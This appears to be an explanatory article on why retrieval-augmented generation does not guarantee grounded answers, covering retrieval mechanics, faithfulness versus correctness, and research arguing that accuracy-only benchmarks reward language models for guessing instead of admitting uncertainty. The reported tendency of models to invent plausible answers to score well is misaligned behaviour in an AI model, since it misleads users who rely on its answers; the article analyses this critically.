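# Why retrieval-augmented generation does not guarantee grounded answers

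## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what grounding means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, then gives that text and the question to a language model, which writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under this name. RAG is now a common way to connect a model to a company's files, a legal database or the web.

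Without a search, a model answers from its parametric memory, the information stored in its weights during training. People can't look up a fact in the weights, and changing one usually requires more training. Documents are easier to work with because people can read, correct and replace them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, describes adding retrieval as a move from a "closed-book" to an "open-book" setting. The hope is that the answer will then be *grounded*, meaning that every claim in it follows from the retrieved text. RAG makes grounded answers more likely but does not guarantee them.

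### One question, step by step

An employee at a hypothetical firm asks its internal assistant how many weeks of parental leave the firm gives in 2026. The assistant's document collection contains the 2026 leave policy, which gives the correct answer of 16 weeks. It also contains the 2023 policy (12 weeks), a page for contractors (no leave) and a blog post about parental leave in general.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into passages, also called chunks, because a whole handbook is too long and covers too many topics to search as one unit. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, itself a small language model, then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

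The system also turns the employee's question into an embedding. The retriever, the component that selects passages, then picks the *k* passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's. Lewis and colleagues measured nearness by the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and trained with *k* set to 5 or 10. Some retrievers instead count the words a passage shares with the question, or use both methods.

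This first search has to be fast, so it is crude. Many systems fetch more passages than they need, then use a slower second model, called a reranker, to score each one against the question more closely. In an experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a word-matching search fetched 30 passages, a reranker reordered them, and the top five went to the language model. The language model, called the generator, receives a prompt containing the passages, the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

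Nothing in this sequence forces the answer to follow from the passages. The original system makes this easy to see, because its authors wrote it down as a formula. In simplified form:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the *k* passages. The first factor is the retriever's score, converted to a probability, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer, conditioned on the passage. The passage makes some answers more probable and others less, but so do the generator's weights, and no term drops to zero because a passage fails to support an answer. Most later systems put all the passages into one prompt and skip the sum, but lack of support still doesn't rule out an answer. An instruction such as "use only the documents below" only adds to the text the generator is conditioned on.

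Older question-answering systems copied their answers from a passage, which guaranteed at least that the words of the answer appeared there. Lewis and colleagues deliberately gave up this guarantee and reported a benefit. On real search questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system was still correct 11.8% of the time, where a copying system would have scored zero. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of those answers, but parametric memory could contribute as well. When the system wrote quiz clues about Hemingway, it relied on a particular passage for the opening of a book title and much less for the rest. Without any retrieval, the generator could complete "The Sun" as *The Sun Also Rises*.

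Still, the retrieved passages strongly influence the answer. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between a 2016 and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When asked for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy, it got 4% right. The test was designed to show that swapping the documents could update the system without retraining, and it did, but this also means that a system with outdated documents gives outdated answers.

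### Where the answer can go wrong

For the employee, the problem can start in the document collection, because the firm never removed the 2023 policy or marked it as superseded. Splitting documents into passages can make this worse. If the year appears only in the title, the passage that gives the number of weeks may read "Employees receive 12 weeks of parental leave", with no date. Wallat and colleagues put the page title in front of every passage, which would help in this case.

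The system then searches the passages. The two policies probably share most of their sentences, so their embeddings will lie close together, and the one figure that differs may barely change them. An embedding captures how similar texts are, not whether a policy is still in force. Magesh and colleagues make the same point about law, where the applicable rule depends on place and period, and a text can look relevant without being so. The contractors' page and the blog post are *distractors*, passages that resemble the question in topic or wording but do not answer it. If *k* is 2, the search can return only the old policy and the blog post. A reranker may fix this or push the right passage further down.

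The generator can still fail when the prompt contains the 2026 policy. It may give an employee the rule for contractors, mix the two policies, or produce a figure that was common in its training text. If the right passage is missing, the prompt lacks *sufficient context*, meaning enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The generator should then abstain, by answering "I don't know" or "the documents I found do not cover 2026". Generators often supply a number anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing have rewarded them for guessing.

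### Faithful and correct

Whether an answer follows from the passages is one question, and whether it is true is another. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the claims in an answer follow from the retrieved passages. *Factual correctness* is truth about the world, whatever the passages contain. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, draw the line in the same place, between source knowledge and world knowledge. All four combinations occur:

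| | Factually correct | Factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The prompt contains the 2026 policy. Answer: 16 weeks. | The prompt contains only the undated passage from the 2023 policy. Answer: 12 weeks. |
| **Unfaithful** | The prompt contains only the blog post, which has no figure for the firm. Answer: 16 weeks. | The prompt contains the 2026 policy. Answer: 14 weeks. |

An abstention makes no claim about the leave and falls outside the table.

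A faithful answer is wrong when the passages are wrong or out of date. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) contains a likely example, in which a system called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco. That was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but false by the time they wrote. A check that only compares the answer with its passages will miss this kind of error.

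*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse case, an answer that is true but unfaithful to the document. The document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Similarly, an employee comes to no harm when a system that found only a blog post correctly answers "16 weeks". The firm should still worry, because the next unsupported number may be wrong and will look just the same.

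Wallat and colleagues use a stricter definition for citations, in which a citation is faithful only if the cited document supports the statement *and* the model used the document to produce it. They suspected that a model often answers from memory and then attaches whichever document seems to match, which they call post-rationalization. To test this, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model built for RAG, had cited in its answers, pasted them into other documents and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had rated relevant but not cited. This shows that a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from, though the 57% applies to planted phrases in one model and is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Most work on RAG uses *faithfulness* to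 mean only that the document supports the statement, which is easier to check.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

The word *hallucination* has been used for failures on both questions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. In machine translation it first meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the document does not support, whether or not it is true. As models began to answer without any document, it came to mean fluent text that is false. The summarization meaning covers the bottom row of the table, and the newest meaning covers the right-hand column. An outdated "12 weeks" is therefore a hallucination only in the newest sense, and a lucky "16 weeks" only in the summarization sense.

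Researchers use "hallucination" both for false statements and for statements that the source doesn't support. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. In RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers, human annotators marked the parts that were unsupported. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, point out that a statement can therefore count as hallucinated in RAGTruth even if it is factually correct. Magesh and colleagues, writing for lawyers, count an answer as hallucinated if it contains incorrect information or wrongly asserts that a source supports it. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) try to separate the two meanings with the labels *factuality hallucination* and *faithfulness hallucination*. Bang and colleagues would exclude plain factual error from the term.

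Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". That question can't be answered without a definition of hallucination. Advertising claims have the same problem. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which, read narrowly, means only that the linked cases exist. Magesh and colleagues observe that marketing material often leaves "hallucination" undefined.

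Ji and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if it adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. If the prompt contains the 2026 policy, the answer "14 weeks" is an intrinsic hallucination. The answer "16 weeks at full pay" contains an extrinsic one if no passage mentions pay, although the addition may well be true.

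In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of such additions, called extrinsic hallucinations, were erroneous. That rate will not carry over to today's much stronger systems, but it is still a reason not to assume that extra detail is harmless.

Usage has also shifted here. Alansari and Luqman (2025) keep Ji and colleagues' definitions in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Agnimo and colleagues use *intrinsic* for any claim that the supplied text does not support, and *extrinsic* for claims that lack support in what the model should have learned in training. By their definition, the remark about full pay would be intrinsic. For RAG, the older definitions are more useful, with the retrieved passages as the source, because they distinguish misreading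 a passage from adding to it.

### What the first experiments found

Early results favored retrieval. On the same set of search questions, Lewis and colleagues' system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best model without retrieval in their comparison. That model had 11 billion parameters, while their generator had 400 million. They also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one without. The raters found the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%. The remaining pairs had no clear winner.

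Shuster and colleagues applied the method to conversation and asked whether retrieval eliminates hallucination. Raters from their own laboratory judged samples of 100 replies. They found some false or muddled content in 68.2% of replies from the model without retrieval, and in 7.9% to 21.5% of replies with retrieval, depending on the design. Even with samples that small, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But raters in both studies judged whether the text was true, not whether it followed from the retrieved passages.

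Retrieval removed most of the errors, but not all of them. When Shuster and colleagues gave the generator 25 passages instead of 5, the share of replies with false content rose from 17.0% to 21.5% in one design and from 7.9% to 19.8% in another. The first increase could be noise, but the second is harder to dismiss and suggests that the remaining errors did not come simply from having too few passages.

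## Theory: the OpenAI account of why models guess

Some of the errors that remain after retrieval is added come from the generator, which was trained before it was connected to a search system. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The team, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, wanted to explain why a model guesses when it could answer "I don't know".

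The September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains guessing in two parts. A model first learns to imitate text, which leads it to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no falsehoods. Developers then refine the model and judge it by tests on which "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score. The paper uses *hallucination* to mean a plausible falsehood, regardless of what any retrieved passage contains.

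In April 2026 Nature published a revision, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It leaves the main theorems and the review of benchmarks nearly unchanged, but adds an experiment on four commercial models and reruns a comparison between two OpenAI models. It also corrects a slip in the proposed scoring rule and renames the proposal from "confidence targets" to "open rubrics". The new title is narrower than the old one, covering what one way of scoring encourages rather than why models hallucinate in general.

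### Why imitation produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model rarely misspells words but readily makes up dates. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid.

The plausible statements of some kind, such as all those that give a person's birthday, divide into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The training text contains only valid statements, which is a generous assumption. Half the items in the Is-It-Valid test are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E.

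Any language model can serve as the judge. If the model would write a statement with a probability above 1/|E|, the judge accepts it, and otherwise the judge rejects it. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The theorem links this rate to the model's own writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a statement from E. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does.

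The proof treats the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Errors fill half the test and are all equally likely, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The judge accepts only what the model writes with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes each wrongly accepted error at least twice as often as the test contains it. Wrong acceptances therefore add at least twice their share of the test to the model's error rate.

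Suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. These make up 15% of the test, because only half of the test is valid statements. A model that imitates the training text well also puts about 30% of its output below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid statements below the threshold make up only a small share of all output, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors, so this part of the error rate is at least 30% − |V|/|E| − δ, which is twice the 15% in the test, minus the two corrections. Adding the two parts of the error rate gives the theorem.

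The theorem's bound is nearly exact for a birthday that never appears in the training text. Leaving leap days aside, a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. With no pattern to go on, a well-trained model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies every error correctly and every valid item incorrectly, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. |V|/|E| is 1/364, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The model's error rate is therefore at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the error rate of guessing a date at random.

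A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If the training text answers such questions with dates, all of this model's output is above the threshold and none of the training text is. δ is then 1, which puts the theorem's lower bound on the error rate below zero.

Pretraining works against this escape. Its objective, cross-entropy loss, penalizes a model for giving low probability to the training text. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, and training tends to make improvements that simple. Adding "I don't know" to the training text reduces guessing only in proportion to how often it appears. If 40% of the answers about obscure birthdays are "I don't know", a model that imitates them well abstains 40% of the time and makes up a date the other 60%.

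Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It means only that similar shares of the model's output and the training text fall above one threshold, whereas *calibration* usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that learns to abstain can lose calibration in the δ sense and still estimate well how likely its answers are to be right.

### Facts that appear only once

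Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a training set, but the facts that appear exactly once give an estimate of how many questions, like the one about the unseen birthday, concern missing facts. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a sample belong to species caught only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species not yet in the sample.

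The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. In Kalai and colleagues' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but their number matters because it indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training data.

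The 20% is also a rounded figure. The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples about birthdays and δ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which fits birthdays better than most facts. The bound can't be improved much in that setting, because Kalai and colleagues describe a learning method that keeps δ at zero and has an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

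The result fits the everyday observation that models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear many times in any large body of text. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. But Kalai and colleagues also note that the singleton rate doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing references. Authors publicize their books and articles, so most references should appear several times.

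This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum error rate and allows for errors with other causes. For references, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Their clearest example of errors from a poor model is letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts correctly by spelling the word out first, so the error came from the method and not from missing information.

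### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. This helps, and the model can now abstain because it no longer has to imitate its training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining.

Observation 1 in the OpenAI paper concerns right-or-wrong grading, in which every response scores 1 or 0, every abstention scores 0, and at least one response scores 1. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. At least one response is correct, so the probabilities that the test-taker assigns to the possible responses being correct must add up to at least 1. There are finitely many responses, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. Giving that response has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.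 For example, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models that search.

The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say. Their more important claim is that influential tests work this way. They reviewed ten benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models) from four popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

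Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and many of them test reasoning or programming more than memory for facts. Still, companies advertise these scores. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results on all three of the benchmarks just named. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a perfect calibration score.

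In OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show what accuracy does not measure. The last column, which is not in the post, subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
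| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them both.

### Stating the penalty in the question

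Some exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing this in the benchmarks that developers already care about. A good result on a specialized hallucination test counts for little against many accuracy scores.

The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability *c* of being right can therefore expect c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. For 0.75 the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the value in the Nature version. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain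 on average by guessing whenever its confidence was above two-thirds.

If graders subtract points for wrong answers without stating the penalty in the question, nothing indicates how cautious a model should be, and developers can argue endlessly about the right level. A model suited to a penalty of 1 will answer too often when the penalty is 9 and abstain too often when it is 0. When the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains, an ability the preprint calls behavioral calibration.

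Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison with and without a stated rule. With no rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and abstained on 2.6%. When the question told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the added guesses were correct. Abstaining had therefore been a good choice on most of those questions, but accuracy scoring gave no credit for it.

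### The experiment in Nature

In the larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a leaderboard would reward a developer for making a model more careful. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucination, they added a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

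The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. "Unstated" means the question did not mention the scoring.

| | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
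| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models, so a developer who cares about the headline score would leave it out. But it also removes many errors. The share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns, falls from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also falls by about two-thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5.

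With the scoring stated, the check helps every model at every penalty. When there is no penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so for the third column Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's fall from 0.71 to 0.61 and its rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore come from different procedures. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, but the rise shows that a developer would not lose accuracy by building in such a check and letting the model adapt it to the instructions.

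The second column also weakens the case for stating the rule, at least for this purpose. A hidden penalty of 1 is enough to make the check worthwhile, and for all models but Gemini the gain is larger than with a stated penalty. Stating the rule helps the scores without the check. Mentioning the penalty in the question is enough to raise GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check because they kept answering when their chance of being right was too low to justify it. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show how much training on such scores would correct this.

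### Do the tests cause the guessing?

OpenAI grants in its blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". According to the first half of the theory, a base model makes up birthdays before anyone has tested it. Benchmark scores also affect a model only through developers, who try out changes and keep those that raise the scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores in effect guide all of development, including the choice of data and algorithms.

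That is plausible, but neither version of the paper measures it. A direct test would train the same model twice and reward abstention in only one of the runs. OpenAI's models provide some evidence against a strong version of the claim. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini and declined to answer half the questions, so a developer can evidently accept a lower headline score in exchange for fewer errors. A weaker claim holds up better, that developers who curb guessing gain nothing on accuracy scores and often lose a few points.

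### Would users accept "I don't know"?

The best-known criticism of the proposal is commercial. In *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, a 2025 essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing accepts the explanation of why models guess but doubts that companies would want to adopt the solution. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a news summary of the essay, gives Xing's example that if ChatGPT admitted ignorance on just 30% of questions, users could soon become frustrated and leave. Xing also argues that a system that estimates its own uncertainty would cost more to run than one that simply answers, because it needs more computation, even if chips and energy became cheaper.

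The Nature experiment supports the point about computation, because its consistency check calls the model three times for each question instead of once. Kalai and colleagues say that other methods are more efficient, so a check could require less computation than this.

The 30% is hypothetical, and there is less reason to worry about it because how often a model abstains depends on the questions and the threshold. SimpleQA includes questions such as which years Santa Anna was vice president, and a model that declines half of these may decline far fewer of the questions people usually ask. The threshold can also vary with the stakes. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz may prefer a guess, while the employee who asks about parental leave would probably rather contact the personnel office than plan around a made-up number.

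Someone still has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, because users rarely state a threshold. A model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge how careful an ordinary user wants it to be.

### Facts the model has but does not use

In the unseen birthday example, the model lacks the fact, but several studies from 2026 suggest that many errors occur because the model has the fact and fails to produce it.

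In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

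By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. The best models encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. So a model may get a rare fact wrong even though the fact is in its weights.

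These percentages don't apply to facts in general. Developers are likely to favor Wikipedia as training text, and much of its content also appears elsewhere, so the sample includes few facts like a birthday given only in a single obituary. Requiring four correct answers is also a strict test of whether a model knows something.

A second study, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), looks at how models combine facts. Each question described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to choose between the two names. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant facts about each person. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In 36–80% of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions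 correctly.

The upper end of that range is less striking than it looks because it comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered both separate questions correctly 98% of the time. Nearly any error it made was therefore likely to fall in this group. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning are more informative. It chose the wrong scientist in 19% of cases when it had answered both separate questions correctly and in 40% when it had not. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

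Supplying the information did not always help as much. Hu and colleagues also asked 500 everyday questions whose prompts contained the decisive detail. The idea is similar to a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models advise walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Four models got between 3.6% and 36.4% of the 500 questions wrong.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight small open models. When a model failed to favor the right first token of an answer, they tried to read that token from the model's intermediate layers. One standard method succeeded in 23–42% of these failures, meaning that the right token scored higher in those layers than the first tokens of other answers of the same kind. A probe trained for the purpose succeeded in 27–31%, against 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels.

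The evidence is weaker for any single answer. Ruscio and Thompson used three reading methods, and all three agreed on only 10–16% of the failures. They warn against treating a readable token as something the model believes. When they strengthened the signal for the right first token in the final layer, the model produced that token in most failures, but the complete answer was then right only 31–38% of the time. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial models.

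This does not affect the general theorem in the OpenAI account, which holds for any model and any cause of misclassification. It does make the singleton rate look less central, since that rate covers only facts that a model never saw. Observation 1 still holds, because a model that half remembers an answer has even more to gain from guessing than one that knows nothing.

The proposed repair has a more serious problem, because a confidence threshold only works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu and colleagues found little sign of this in their scientist questions. They tried several standard uncertainty measures on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The measures scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models may do better, but a stated penalty would do little to prevent errors like these.

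### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues write in the blog post that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain, although Xing reads the preprint as proof that they are "mathematically inevitable". The preprint describes a system that could not hallucinate because it answers only a fixed set of questions from a database and calculations with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on this work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that later training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate only for models with a small δ. Pretraining produces such models, but later training need not keep δ small.

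Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether giving up calibration would be enough to prevent hallucination. They use Kalai and Vempala's simpler 2024 framework, which has no prompts, and define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement that was not in its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if its training data leaves out enough of what is true. A model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate.

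This is compatible with the database example, since a database that repeats stored answers produces nothing new, but it makes the denial less comforting. In this framework, a model can't avoid hallucination through poor calibration alone, and has to stop making statements that go beyond its data.

The result rests on the strong assumption that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly state sums it has never seen. Errors are therefore inevitable for a model that cannot tell true from false about some kind of fact and answers anyway, but not for models in general.

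## Theory: what the OpenAI account implies for retrieval

The OpenAI account covers retrieval only briefly, in a paragraph of the preprint headed "Search (and reasoning) are not panaceas". There, Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, citing Lewis and colleagues and Shuster and colleagues, among others. But they add that Observation 1, by which abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, holds for any language model, including one with RAG. Such grading still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't lead to a confident answer. Search may also fail to help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", or with other intrinsic hallucinations.

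In the blog post, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100%, however well a model searches, because some real questions are unanswerable. In the Nature version, they make the same point with the example of a birthday that nobody has listed. They also present retrieval more favorably there, dropping the paragraph on panaceas and naming retrieval and tool use among "effective mitigations" in the abstract. They don't explain the change, and it may only reflect a shorter discussion section.

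OpenAI has not proved that RAG cannot work. Observation 1 compares guessing with abstaining on a question the model is unsure about, but it doesn't establish how many such questions there are. Suppose a model is unsure about 60 of 100 questions without search and only 10 with search. The observation is true in both cases, but the model has far fewer occasions to guess with search. An accuracy below 100% also doesn't imply any hallucination, since the model can abstain.

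The observation is also about tests, whereas nobody grades the answers employees get from the firm's assistant. It still matters to the firm because developers used such tests to choose and tune the generator. The firm may also repeat the problem by testing several assistants on its own questions and buying the one with the most right answers.

### Answering or abstaining after a search

This example is an inference from Kalai and colleagues' account, which doesn't work through a case with retrieved passages. The employee asks about parental leave in 2026, for which the right answer is 16 weeks. The search returns only the general blog post, which mentions that many firms give 12 weeks. The model assigns "12 weeks" a probability of 0.4 and every other answer a lower one. In a second case, the search also returns the undated passage from the 2023 policy, and the probability of "12 weeks" rises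 to 0.9.

The table shows the score that the model can expect, by its own estimate, from answering "12 weeks". Abstaining scores 0 throughout.

| Passages in the prompt | Confidence in "12 weeks" | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 |
| Blog post and 2023 policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |

When the prompt contains only the blog post, the model's best response depends on the scoring rule. It should guess under plain accuracy, but say "I don't know" if wrong answers carry a penalty of 3. Once the old policy is in the prompt, the model should answer under either rule, and it will be wrong. Better grading can therefore stop the model from guessing, but not from placing too much confidence in bad evidence.

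Raising the penalty for wrong answers is a poor solution. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed 9 for abstaining to be the better choice, and the model would then also withhold every correct answer with the same confidence.

However, 0.9 may be a reasonable confidence. If nine in ten undated passages in the firm's collection are still in force, the model is well calibrated and the employee was unlucky. If only half are in force, a model that always answers from them will average 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on such questions, so a test with enough of them would expose the problem. Scoring by accuracy alone would give the developer no reason to fix it. Penalties could therefore help here too, but only if test writers include misleading passages. SimpleQA, the test in the Nature experiment, contains only questions, without passages.

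Even then, the model can learn only from what the prompt contains. If nothing in the text distinguishes the 2023 rule from a current one, training can make the model less likely to rely on any undated passage, including the correct ones, but it can't supply the missing date. The firm has to fix that problem in the collection or the search.

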